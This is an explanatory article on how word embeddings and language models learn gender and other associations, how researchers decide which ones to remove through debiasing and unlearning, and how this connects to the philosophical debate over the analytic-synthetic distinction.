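# Deciding which learned associations are part of a word's meaning and which to remove

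## What a learned association is and why some are removed

A learned association is a tendency, acquired by a language model or other system as it trains on text, to treat one word or idea as similar to another or as making the other more likely. For example, a model may associate *queen* with *female*, *nurse* with *female*, and *virus* with *weapon*. A model without such tendencies would be useless. But some of them lead a model to treat people unfairly or to help someone do harm, and researchers have developed methods for removing them after training. Training does not separate the associations to remove from the ones to keep, so whoever uses such a method has to decide.

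An association is definitional when it holds because of what a word means. A queen is a female monarch, so the link with *female* is part of the word's meaning. An association is contingent when it reflects how the world, or the training text, happens to be. Most nurses are women, but a man can be a nurse, so the link between *nurse* and *female* is contingent. An unwanted association is one that someone has decided to remove. It can be definitional or contingent, and true or false.

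### Words as vectors

Linguists noticed in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, an observation called the distributional hypothesis. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with *ongchoi*, a recent borrowing from Cantonese. A reader who sees the word in sentences about garlic, rice and salty leaves, and has seen *spinach* and *chard* in similar sentences, can guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

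A program can get to the same place by counting. It takes a word and counts how often every other word occurs within, say, four places of it. The counts form a list of numbers, or vector. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, *cherry* occurs near *pie* 442 times and near *computer* twice, while *digital* occurs near *pie* 5 times and near *computer* 1,670 times. The usual way to compare two such vectors *u* and *v* is cosine similarity:

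$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it keeps a common word from looking similar to everything just because its counts are large. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The result is about 0.97 for *cherry* and *strawberry* and about 0.02 for *cherry* and *digital*, using the columns for *computer*, *data*, *result*, *pie* and *sugar*.

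Raw counts make very long vectors that consist mostly of zeros. A word embedding is a shorter list, often of 300 numbers, which a learning algorithm adjusts until words used in similar ways are close together. Two words can be close even if they don't often appear side by side. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, observed that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend not to mention a nurse's gender when it is the expected one. But the vector for *nurse* is closer to *female* than to *male*, because the algorithm also uses the other contexts that *nurse* shares with words about women.

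### Probabilities for the next word

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Models learn to do this through pre-training, the term used in *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. A learned association shows up as a shift in these probabilities.

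In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) use prompts like "The king laughed because" and "The salesperson laughed because". *He* should be far more probable than *she* after the first prompt, but nothing in the second favours either pronoun. They score each prompt by subtracting the probability of *she* from the probability of *he*, so a positive score means a male lean. Both a word's definition and a stereotype can change the score, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between them.

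The gender associations that models learn for occupations have an obvious source in the training text. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) searched Dolma, the training corpus of the open language model OLMo, for sentences that pair an occupation with gendered words. Only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones, and *homemaker* had the highest female share, at 84.8%. When the model was asked to write about the same occupations, the share of women in its output correlated strongly with the share in the corpus.

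### Queen and nurse on one scale

A sentence in which a nurse is *she* counts as much in training as one in which a queen is *she*, because the objective scores predictions by their accuracy, whatever made them accurate.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, measured both kinds of word in the same way. They found the gender direction of an embedding built from Wikipedia, which is the direction that best separates pairs such as *she* and *he*. A word's score is how far its vector extends along that direction, with negative numbers for female. They also used the co-occurrence counts to calculate what each score would have been if the embedding had reproduced the text without error.

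| Word | Score implied by the text | Score in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |

*Nurse* is more female than *queen* in the embedding, although *queen* is the more female of the two in the text. Choosing the strongest associations as the definitional ones would keep *nurse* and *housekeeper* ahead of *queen*, and might lose *king* altogether. The group averages are hardly more help. Ignoring sign, the average association is 0.522 for 164 words that people had judged properly gendered and 0.450 for 68 that they had judged stereotyped. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the groups came from these earlier human judgements. They formally define a word as biased whenever its statistics differ between the two members of a gendered pair, and they note that *queen* meets this definition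 just as a stereotyped word does.

Embeddings of that type are now old technology, but newer models show the same pattern. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 for short narratives about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. The odds that a nurse was a woman were 7.4 times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times those for an artist. The study ran this test after pre-training and after each of the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Those later stages roughly tripled the overall odds of a female character, but the stereotypes remained, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), an audit of 22 models, likewise found that almost all of them used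 *she* too often for jobs stereotyped as female.

### What makes an association harmful

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) applies the same similarity test to many groups of words in a widely used embedding. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, with an effect size of 1.50 on a measure with a maximum of 2. European American first names were closer to pleasant words than African American ones, with an effect size of 1.41. Nobody wants to remove the first association, but the second causes harm when people build programs on the embedding. For example, a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words will lower a sentence's score for containing an African American name.

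Accuracy does not separate the harmless associations from the harmful ones either. In the same study, the gender lean of 50 occupation words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs, so a good part of what the embedding held about nurses was true, though not all of it. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared employment figures with ratings of how stereotypically male or female people considered each job. Once the ratings were included, the employment figures no longer explained the embedding's lean.

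Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use *bias* for any prior information that a learner takes from data and *prejudice* for the harmful part of it, and they hold that the two can be distinguished only by their consequences. If they are right, no algorithm could find the prejudice by inspecting the text or the vectors alone. Someone who knows the society in question would have to point it out.

As a result, a stereotype in a language model can compete with what a text states. If a passage refers to a technician as *they*, mentions a customer who is *she*, and then returns to the technician, the right pronoun is *they*. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) intervened on the internal activity of several models at this point and found three processes working together: one retrieves the pronoun given for the technician, one repeats the latest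 pronoun, and one supplies the stereotypical pronoun for the job. A weighted mixture of the three accounted for between 91% and 99.5% of the models' answers.

### Debiasing, knowledge editing and unlearning

Debiasing means changing a model so that it relies less on stereotypes about social groups. In the standard example, debiasing should remove the association of *nurse* or *receptionist* with *she* but keep the associations of *queen* with *she* and *father* with *he*, along with everything the model has learned that is unrelated to gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues would also keep facts about particular people and the ability to go on using a person's pronouns once that person has stated them. A model with no information about gender could not use pronouns this way, and it would translate badly into languages such as German or Czech, where the form of a noun depends on gender.

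Knowledge editing means changing a chosen fact in a trained model without retraining it. When a country elects a new president, the model should give the new name instead of the old one, however the user phrases the question. It should still name the presidents of other countries correctly. Some answers that nobody listed should also change, such as the president's party or home town. An edit's scope is the set of other answers that should change with it, and much of the difficulty is deciding which answers belong in that set. Debiasing can use the same techniques. Limisiewicz and colleagues, for example, use model editing to cut the link between an occupation and a pronoun.

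Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour, such as private data, copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge like how to turn a virus into a weapon. Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both harmful and beneficial uses. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) give reasons for removing such knowledge after training instead of leaving it out of the training text. Developers often have little control over what a huge web corpus contains, and filtering out a dual-use subject would also remove knowledge that has harmless uses. Developers can also teach a model to refuse, but attackers can get round refusals. Unlearning is meant to remove the ability itself, though Kale and Harris caution that current methods may only hide it.

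Whoever runs the procedure marks the boundary with two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples on which its behavior should not change. Testers then measure whether the model still produces the forgotten material and whether it performs as well as before on the retained material. They need both measurements because a model that produced only gibberish would pass the first.

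The choice of examples matters a lot. If the forget set is about making a poison and the retain set is about medieval history, a method that removes all of a model's knowledge of chemistry can score well on both. Kale and Harris object to existing benchmarks, including the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, for roughly this reason. In their own benchmark, they match each harmful use of a concept with a harmless use of the same concept.

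### Two questions, four cases

All three practices require deciding whether an association should be removed. This is a separate question from whether it is part of a word's meaning. Associations that are part of the meaning sometimes should be removed and sometimes should be kept, and the same is true of those that are not.

| | Keep | Remove |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | queen and female | a slur and the contempt it carries |
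| Contingent | Marie Curie and woman | nurse and female |

Whether an association is part of a word's meaning and whether it should be removed are separate questions. The usual examples in this literature, *queen* and *nurse*, make them easy to confuse, because the association that is part of the meaning is kept and the accidental one is removed. The other two cells cover associations that are part of the meaning but are removed, and accidental ones that are kept.

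An association can be part of a word's meaning and still be one that a developer has reason to remove. Jurafsky and Martin count connotation, the emotional or evaluative colour of a word, as an aspect of its meaning. *Knockoff* and *replica* can name the same object, but part of knowing the words is knowing that *knockoff* is disparaging. On that account, contempt is part of a slur's meaning just as *female* is part of the meaning of *queen*. A developer may still not want that contempt to affect what a model writes about the people the slur targets. But a model with no trace of the contempt could not recognise an insult or explain to a learner of English why the word is hurtful.

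The fact that Marie Curie was a woman is not part of any word's meaning, but a model needs it to identify the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, an example from Limisiewicz and colleagues. Nearly all of a model's knowledge about the world is contingent in the same way, from capital cities to the boiling points of metals, so removing every contingent association would leave little more than the definitions of words.

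The cell for *nurse* is less certain than the table suggests, because the association is useful in some cases and harmful in others. A model needs it to answer correctly when a user asks what proportion of American nurses are women, but it can put a man at a disadvantage when an employer uses the model to rank applicants for a nursing post. Gadhia and colleagues compare their model with labour statistics throughout but say they do not regard the statistics as a target. Arvind Narayanan, one of the three who ran the tests on flowers and names, argued against trying to sanitise language in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*. He would treat the biases as part of the language and specify explicitly in machine learning which of them are acceptable. The association between *nurse* and *female* would then stay in the model, and the decision about it would be made when the model is used. The builder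 of a hiring tool can make that decision, but this does little to address worries about *virus* and *weapon*, where an attacker may control the use.

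## Whether meaning can be separated from fact

Sorting associations into definitional and contingent ones assumes that what a word means differs from what happens to be true of the things it names. In 1951 the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued that nobody had managed to explain this difference, though most people find it obvious. If he was right, someone who keeps the association between *queen* and *female* but removes the one between *nurse* and *female* is choosing where to draw the line between meaning and fact rather than discovering where it lies.

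### Analytic and synthetic sentences

Philosophers usually put the question in terms of whole sentences. An analytic sentence is true because of what its words mean, while a true synthetic sentence is true because of how the world is. *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence and "Pediatricians are rich" as an example of a synthetic one. The first needs no checking, and a person who denied it would seem not to know the word, whereas checking the second would require finding out what pediatricians earn. "Queens are female" looks analytic in the same way, and "Most nurses are women" is synthetic.

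Immanuel Kant, who gave the distinction its modern form in the eighteenth century, called a judgement analytic when the subject's concept already contains the predicate. In his example, the concept of a body contains extension in space but not weight. Containment is a metaphor, and it is easy to confuse it with association. Many people cannot think of Columbus without thinking of the discovery of America, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but the discovery is not part of what his name means.

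In 1884, the German logician Gottlob Frege replaced the metaphor with a criterion that does not depend on what comes to mind. On his account, a sentence is analytic if it is a logical truth or if replacing words with synonyms can turn it into one. A logical truth is true because of its logical form alone. For example, "All doctors that specialize on children are doctors" stays true whatever nouns and verbs one puts into it, as in "All cats that chase mice are cats". "All pediatricians are doctors" does not have this form, because similar replacements can produce "All mice are cats". But it is still analytic, because replacing *pediatrician* with its synonym, "doctor that specializes on children", turns it into the first sentence. The criterion is harder to apply to some sentences, such as "If something is red, then it's colored". This seems analytic, but nobody has found what to add to *colored*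 to get a definition of *red*.

### Quine's argument

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) accepts logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married". But "No bachelor is married" becomes a logical truth only if *bachelor* and *unmarried man* are synonyms, so he asks what makes them synonyms and works through the possible answers.

A lexicographer who defines *bachelor* as "unmarried man" is reporting how speakers already use the word. The definition is evidence that the two expressions are synonyms, but it doesn't make them synonyms. Quine allows one exception, since inventing an abbreviation and announcing what it stands for does create a synonym, but few ordinary words began that way.

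Another answer is that two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never turns a truth into a falsehood. Quine excludes from this test phrases like "bachelor of arts" and remarks about how many letters a word has. Suppose every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. In a language that only states which things have which properties, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would then pass the test, although they differ in meaning.

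Swapping one expression for another works as a test of synonymy if the language contains the word *necessarily*. "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men" is true, while "Necessarily, all and only creatures with hearts are creatures with kidneys" is false. But the test needs a sense of *necessarily* that applies only to analytic sentences. Quine calls the argument "not flatly circular, but something like it", because it explains analyticity by synonymy, synonymy by swapping, and swapping by a word that nobody could understand without already understanding analyticity.

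Rudolf Carnap had hoped to do better with artificial languages, whose rules can state outright which sentences are analytic. Quine replies that such a rule lists the sentences called analytic without explaining what "analytic" means, and someone else could write a different list. In a passage added to the 1961 edition, he compares asking which truths are basic with asking which points in Ohio are starting points, since a town is a starting point only for a particular journey. The same objection applies to a debiasing method that begins with a list of words headed "definitional", because the heading alone doesn't explain what the words have in common.

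The last proposal is that an analytic sentence is one that holds whatever anyone observes. Quine's answer is that observations never test a sentence by itself. If a thermometer gives an unexpected reading, the prediction may have been wrong, but the thermometer may also be faulty, or a law used in designing it may be false. One can therefore keep any sentence by changing enough others, and no sentence is beyond revision. Even the logical law that every statement is either true or false has come under suspicion, as a way of simplifying quantum mechanics. People would give up "There are brick houses on Elm Street" easily and a law of logic very reluctantly, but for Quine that is a difference of degree. (His picture of beliefs as a connected web returns when someone edits one fact in a model and has to decide which others should change.)

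Quine also explains why the distinction is tempting. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and it would also be false if *killed* meant *begat*. So truth depends on both language and the world, and it seems natural to divide each sentence's truth into a part that comes from language and a part that comes from fact. An analytic sentence would then be one with no factual part. Quine thinks this division makes sense for science as a whole but not for individual sentences.

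### Two replies

In *In Defense of a Dogma*, Grice and Strawson (1956) object that Quine infers that there is no analytic-synthetic distinction from the fact that nobody has explained it. People who use the words *analytic* and *synthetic* mostly agree about which sentences are which, even for sentences they have never seen before. Agreement over an open-ended set of cases is good evidence that they are responding to some difference. Grice and Strawson admit that a shared mistake could produce the same agreement, but a critic would have to demonstrate the mistake, which finding fault with definitions does not do.

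They also think Quine asks for too much in wanting a strict definition that uses no related term. *Morally wrong* and *blameworthy* would fail that test, but few people conclude that they are meaningless. If no two expressions are really synonyms, it is also hard to see how one translation could be correct and another incorrect, or how anyone could say what a sentence means.

Grice and Strawson explain the distinction between meaning and fact informally. In their example, a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. His listeners wouldn't believe him, but they would have to admit he was right if the child explained the theory and answered questions about it. If the man instead says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he isn't exaggerating or describing some freak of growth, his listeners don't know what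 he is claiming, so they don't know what would convince them. Grice and Strawson base the distinction on this difference between not believing someone and not understanding him.

Their test gives a usable result for the standard examples in debiasing. If someone says that the new nurse is a man, a listener may be mildly surprised but will understand the sentence. If someone says that the country's new queen is a man, the listener will look for another sense of *queen*. The responses differ even though an embedding may place *nurse* further towards *female* than it places *queen*.

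Grice and Strawson are willing to accept that people could give up any sentence, but they distinguish giving it up because it is discovered to be false from giving it up because its words have come to mean something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a doctor who proposes a better test for polio, which leaves the meaning of *polio* unchanged, with a feminist who proposes that *bachelor* should include unmarried women, which would change the meaning of *bachelor*. Grice and Strawson concede that in some parts of science it may be pointless to ask which kind of revision has taken place, but they deny that this affects the clear cases.

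Boghossian (1996), in *Analyticity Reconsidered*, separates two ideas that the word *analytic* had covered. The first is that meaning alone makes some sentences true, with no contribution from the world. Boghossian agrees with Quine in rejecting this, since snow was either white or not white before anyone had a sentence to say so. The second is that understanding some sentences is enough to justify believing them. Boghossian defends this claim about knowledge, arguing that it survives Quine's objections.

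He argues that anyone who denies that there are facts about whether two words mean the same should also deny that there are facts about what words mean. If *cow* means something definite, it would be very odd if there were no fact about whether the French *vache* means the same thing, since nothing is special about the letters of *cow*. Quine came to accept that there are no facts about meaning, but most philosophers reject that conclusion.

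The alternative is to say that facts about synonymy exist but that no two different words have the same meaning. Quine can't easily say this, because he allows that someone can create a synonym by stipulation. If two words can come to share a meaning that way, they can presumably do so in other ways. The only contrary argument Boghossian finds is that a word's meaning depends on everything its speaker believes. Even if that were true, synonyms would be rare but still possible. The usual case for it also relies on a theory most philosophers have abandoned, which equates a sentence's meaning with the way of testing it. In later work, Boghossian still held that Quine was right about truth by meaning alone, but that Quine's criticisms do not extend to the claim about knowledge.

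The two replies make it hard to maintain that there is no distinction between meaning and fact, but they are less help to someone who has to sort ten thousand words. Boghossian gives reasons to think that there are facts about which words share a meaning. He gives no procedure for discovering these facts, and he leaves open whether speakers can always do so by reflection.

### A distinction without a sharp edge

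Quine's explanation in terms of degree does not fit the examples well. "There have been black dogs" is about as secure as any belief, but nobody would call it true by definition. "A fortnight is two weeks" is true by definition, yet so little depends on it that speakers could easily change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses examples like these to argue that being hard to give up and being analytic are different properties.

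However, the clear cases are fewer than they look. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who admired Quine's attack but thought it went too far, tested supposedly analytic sentences by imagining far-fetched discoveries. Suppose scientists found nerves and organs inside some pencils, and every pencil that had ever existed turned out to be a living thing. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam holds that people could then say that pencils had turned out to be organisms. He allows that they might instead say that there are no pencils, but he thinks words like *pencil* mostly work in the first way. If so, "Pencils are artifacts" isn't analytic, although it sounds analytic. He even wonders whether pediatricians could turn out to be Martian spies instead of doctors. He makes an exception for a small class of words whose meaning comes directly from their construction, such as *hunter*, one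 who hunts.

Hesitation over whether a sentence is analytic (true by its meaning alone) doesn't always come from a problem with the distinction between meaning and fact. Quine said he did not know whether "Everything green is extended" is analytic, and he blamed the word *analytic* for his hesitation. Grice and Strawson reply that the same hesitation arises over whether the sentence is true, because ordinary usage has never settled whether a point of green light counts as extended.

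The distinction between meaning and fact therefore survives, with clear cases at each end and a wide range of unclear ones between them. For the unclear cases, a system's purpose can determine where to draw the line. The remark about Ohio allows this, since a town can be the starting point of a particular journey. Someone building a translation system and someone building a hiring tool could list different associations as definitional, and each could justify the list by the system's purpose, but not by claiming that the language required it.

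### What a speaker has to know

Some associations belong to a word's meaning in a looser sense. A tiger can be an albino and a butterfly can lose its wings, so neither "Tigers are striped" nor "Butterflies have wings" is analytic. Putnam (1970) made the same point in *Is Semantics Possible*, where a green lemon that never ripens is abnormal but still a lemon, and a three-legged tiger is abnormal but still a tiger. Yet a person who doesn't know that tigers have stripes doesn't know what *tiger* means.

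Putnam explains this with the stereotype, a conventional idea of what a thing looks like, does or is. He is not concerned with malicious stereotypes, except where the language itself is malicious. A linguistic community requires its members to know certain stereotypes. For example, if someone points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, there is little point in talking to him about tigers. A stereotype need not be accurate, though most roughly are.

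To find out what a stereotype includes, Putnam imagines an adult with excellent English who has somehow never learned the word *tiger* and asks people what it means. If stripes belong to the stereotype, people will typically mention them. Someone who asked about *nurse* would have to be told something about caring for the sick, but it is less obvious that they would have to be told anything about women. A person who believed that half of all nurses were men would be wrong about the profession but would seem to know the word. Putnam also insists that the requirements vary between cultures. English speakers must be able to tell a tiger from a leopard but not an elm from a beech, and he imagines a tribe whose language requires its speakers to tell elms from beeches. Knowing the word *nurse* might therefore have required associating it with women at one time and not at another.

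The link between *tiger* and *striped* holds partly because of what *tiger* means, but not every tiger is striped. Anyone who keeps an association because it is definitional may therefore be keeping something false of some individuals. In Putnam's more extreme example, the stereotype of a *witch* in New England three hundred years ago included pacts with Satan and the power to cause sickness. Speakers had to know this stereotype even though it was true of nobody.

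### Four legs and red barns

Psychologists have found a related distinction in how people think about kinds of things. Prasada and Dillingham (2006), in *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception*, report six experiments comparing properties such as having four legs, for a dog, with properties such as being brown. The experiments gave evidence that people see a principled connection between being a dog and having four legs. People think a dog has four legs by virtue of being a dog, but they see being brown only as a property many dogs have.

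A principled connection affects several judgements. People expect dogs in general to have four legs, and they accept "because it is a dog" as an explanation of why a particular animal has four. They also think that a dog ought to have four legs and that something is wrong with one that has three. Barns, by contrast, are often red, but "because it is a barn" does not explain why a building is red, and nothing is wrong with a grey one. That connection is called statistical because it reflects only how many barns are red. A high proportion is not enough to make a connection principled, since a large share of dogs wear collars but no one thinks they do so because they are dogs.

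Neither connection is definitional, because a three-legged dog is still a dog. But a method that divides associations into definitions and mere statistics cannot represent the difference between them, and that difference may matter more for people than for dogs. Prasada and Dillingham's examples do not concern occupations, so applying the distinction to them is an extrapolation. One person may associate nurses with women only because most nurses are women. Another may feel that women are suited to nursing and that there is something odd about a man who does it. The second association includes a view about how people ought to be, which is a good reason to remove it from a model. But both people will often write *she* after *nurse*, so pronoun counts would look the same in either case.

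### Bias and meaning in word embeddings

The dispute over embeddings repeats much of the philosophical one, though its participants seldom say so. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, who found the associations between flowers, first names and pleasantness, claimed in the title of their 2016 preprint that semantics derived from text "necessarily contain human biases". *Science* published a version in 2017 with only the weaker claim that such semantics "contain human-like biases" in its title. The abstract changed similarly, placing the imprint of historic biases in "language itself" in the preprint and in "text corpora" in the published version.

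Someone could in principle avoid the biases of a particular text corpus by assembling a different one. But if the biases belong to language itself, no choice of text would avoid them, and a program that learned what words mean would have to learn the biases too.

The argument for the stronger claim is that a program learns to associate both *queen* and *nurse* with women from the same source, the words that appear near each of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues, and later Limisiewicz and colleagues, nevertheless set out to weaken the gender association of occupations while leaving that of words like *queen* intact. They can attempt this because people specify which words should keep their gender, so the method doesn't rely on word counts alone.

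The evidence supports one part of the inseparability claim. The scores of *queen* and *nurse* in the Wikipedia embedding are evidence against using strength to pick out the definitional associations, but they don't rule out a statistic that does better. Quine's argument gives a reason to doubt that one exists, because text records how people use words, and that use reflects what people mean and what they believe at once.

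It may still be right to draw a line between meaning and bias, even though the text contains no criterion for it. That absence doesn't prove the two are the same, just as the absence of a strict definition didn't prove that nothing is analytic. Speakers can say that a male nurse is a nurse and that a king is not a queen, and they can make such judgements about words on which nobody has instructed them. Quine's own conclusion also gives no reason to leave associations alone. He held that when people revise their beliefs rationally, they do so on pragmatic grounds, and preventing harm to job applicants is one.

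A better objection to removal is that removing one association may damage others. If a word's associations depend on one another, weakening the link between *nurse* and *female* may also alter what the model has learned about midwives or hospitals. Quine's holism makes such damage likely, but its size has to be measured and could differ from one method to another.

Narayanan prefers to leave the biases in and specify which are acceptable, but this depends on the same human judgement as removing them. Someone still has to decide that associating flowers with pleasantness is acceptable and that associating African American names with unpleasantness is not. He and the people who debias embeddings therefore disagree mainly about where to apply that judgement, in the vectors or in the systems that use them.

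Putnam's example of witches suggests why the type of model matters to that choice. A present-day speaker knows that witches were supposed to make pacts with Satan but doesn't believe it of anyone. A standard word embedding has trouble separating knowledge of a stereotype from reliance on it, because it gives *nurse* a single vector, whose closeness to *female* represents both what people tend to think about nurses and a guess about a particular nurse. A language model's response depends on the rest of the text, so it could describe the stereotype when asked and not apply it when writing about a male nurse. Trinley and colleagues found separate processes for stated and stereotypical pronouns, which gives this some support, though the two processes compete and the stereotypical one sometimes prevails.

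## Word lists that mark gender as part of a word's meaning

A word embedding has one vector for each word, so anyone who wants *nurse* to lose its association with women and *queen* to keep it has to decide word by word. Removing gender from the embedding altogether, as Ben Schmidt proposed in 2015, avoids this decision. Bolukbasi and colleagues, working independently, wanted to keep gender for words that have it by definition. Their 2016 method relies on a list of those words, and much of the later work on debiasing embeddings began as an attempt to improve the list or do without it.

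### Finding the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a public embedding of 3 million words and phrases, trained on Google News. For most of their experiments, they kept 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases and scaled every vector to length 1.

Subtracting the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* gives a rough gender direction. But a single pair of words is unreliable, since *man*, for example, is also a verb and an exclamation. They therefore used ten pairs: *she* and *he*, *her* and *his*, *woman* and *man*, *Mary* and *John*, *herself* and *himself*, *daughter* and *son*, *mother* and *father*, *gal* and *guy*, *girl* and *boy*, and *female* and *male*. For each pair *D<sub>i</sub>* they calculated the midpoint *μ<sub>i</sub>* and then combined the two words' deviations from it:

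$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\;\sum_{w\in D_i}\frac{(w-\mu_i)^{\top}(w-\mu_i)}{|D_i|}$$

Here each *w* is a row of 300 numbers and |*D<sub>i</sub>*| is 2, the number of words in the pair. Subtracting the midpoint removes what the two words share, such as referring to a parent, and leaves only how they differ. The gender direction *g* is the first principal component, the direction along which these deviations vary most. It accounted for most of the variation among the ten pairs.

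The gender direction does not separate definitions from stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers in the United States for words that are male or female by definition, such as *waitress*, and words that are stereotypically male or female, such as *sewing*. They then checked how often each word was closer to the member of a pair, such as *she* and *he*, that matched its gender. With *she* and *he*, this was true for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. With *Mary* and *John*, it was true for 75% and 87%. A program that uses only the gender direction therefore has no good way to treat *waitress* and *sewing* differently, so it needs a word list.

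### Neutralising and equalising

The method changes the vectors in two steps. The first, neutralising, applies to every word that is not on the list. It subtracts the part of the word's vector that lies along the gender direction and scales the result back to length 1:

$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

The second step, equalising, applies to pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. It makes the two words identical except for gender and places them at equal distances on either side of neutral. If *μ* is the midpoint of the pair and *e* is one of its words, then

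$$\nu=\mu-(\mu\cdot g)\,g,\qquad e'=\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{(e\cdot g)\,g-(\mu\cdot g)\,g}{\|(e\cdot g)\,g-(\mu\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

The vector *ν* is the part the two words share after gender is removed. The fraction equals *g* for one word and −*g* for the other, and the square root ensures that the new vectors have length 1.

An example with invented numbers shows why the method needs both steps. Suppose each word's vector had only three entries, and the first measured the word's position along the gender direction, with positive numbers for female.

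| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| babysit | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.80, 0.60) |
| grandmother | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | (0.70, 0.64, 0.32) |
| grandfather | (−0.60, 0.80, 0) | (−0.70, 0.64, 0.32) |

At first, *babysit* has a similarity of 0.97 to *grandmother* and 0.15 to *grandfather*. Neutralising *babysit* changes these to 0.77 and 0.64. A gap remains because *babysit* is also closer to *grandmother* in the other two entries. Equalising gives *grandmother* and *grandfather* the average of their values in those two entries but keeps their genders opposite. Both similarities then become 0.70.

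Equalising also removes some differences that have nothing to do with stereotypes. For example, *grandfather* can be a verb meaning to exempt existing cases from a regulation, but *grandmother* is not used this way. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a softer version of the method for applications where such differences matter, though it removed less of the bias. In the main version, a word that is on the list but not in any equalised pair keeps its original vector.

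### How the researchers compiled the list

Bolukbasi and colleagues began the list with WordNet, a database of English words and their definitions. They searched the definition of each of the 26,377 words, in its most frequent sense, for any of 14 words: *female*, *male*, *woman*, *man*, *girl*, *boy*, *sister*, *brother*, *daughter*, *son*, *grandmother*, *grandfather*, *wife* and *husband*. The search found hundreds of candidates, not all of them gendered. The definition of *mating*, for instance, mentions a male and a female, but the word applies to both.

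They then went through the candidates by hand and kept the words that seemed clearly gendered. When in doubt, they counted a word as neutral, because they had web search in mind, where a word's gender association could push women's pages down the results. They therefore counted all clothing as neutral. WordNet defines a *vest* as a men's undergarment, for example, but people of any gender can wear one. This left 218 words, fewer than one in a hundred candidates.

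Bolukbasi and colleagues call the choice subjective and say that it should ideally depend on the application. They did not apply the rule about doubtful cases very consistently. They point out that some women have beards and that men have small amounts of estrogen, yet *beard* and *estrogen* are on the list. The list includes *baritone* but not *soprano*. It also includes *housewife*, *maid*, *handyman*, *diva* and *feminism*, as well as *deer* and *lion*, perhaps because their definitions mention the male's antlers or mane. There is a good reason to include *housewife*, since a housewife is a woman by definition, but a much weaker one to include *feminism*, which names a set of ideas that men can hold too.

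Nobody could check 3 million entries this way, so Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on the 26,377 words, using the 218 as examples of gendered ones, and ran it on the rest of the embedding. This extended the list to 6,449 words. On words held back from training, the classifier had an F-score of 0.627. The F-score is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when the classifier misses gendered words or labels neutral ones as gendered. The classifier's accuracy was above 99%, but a classifier that labeled every word neutral would have matched that, because so few words are gendered.

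The classifier also learned from the same biased vectors that the method was supposed to correct. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, object that it therefore treats stereotypes as signs of gender, and they cite *blondes* as a word it wrongly marked as gendered. Such mistakes matter because the method does not neutralise words on the list. The list also differs between versions of the method. The full list in the data that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues released with their code has 1,441 words, not 6,449.

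### What the crowd ratings measured

To test the method, Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate analogies of the form "she is to *x* as he is to *y*". The program looked for pairs of words whose vectors were fairly close together and differed in the same direction as those for *she* and *he*. Ten crowd workers then judged whether each of the top 150 analogies made sense and whether it reflected a gender stereotype.

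Bolukbasi and colleagues report that debiasing reduced the share of word pairs judged stereotyped from 19% to 6%. The pairs *nurse* and *surgeon*, *sewing* and *carpentry*, and *midwife* and *doctor* no longer appeared. For the analogy "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what?", the debiased embedding gave *physician* instead of *nurse*. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed, so the method did not noticeably damage the rest of the embedding.

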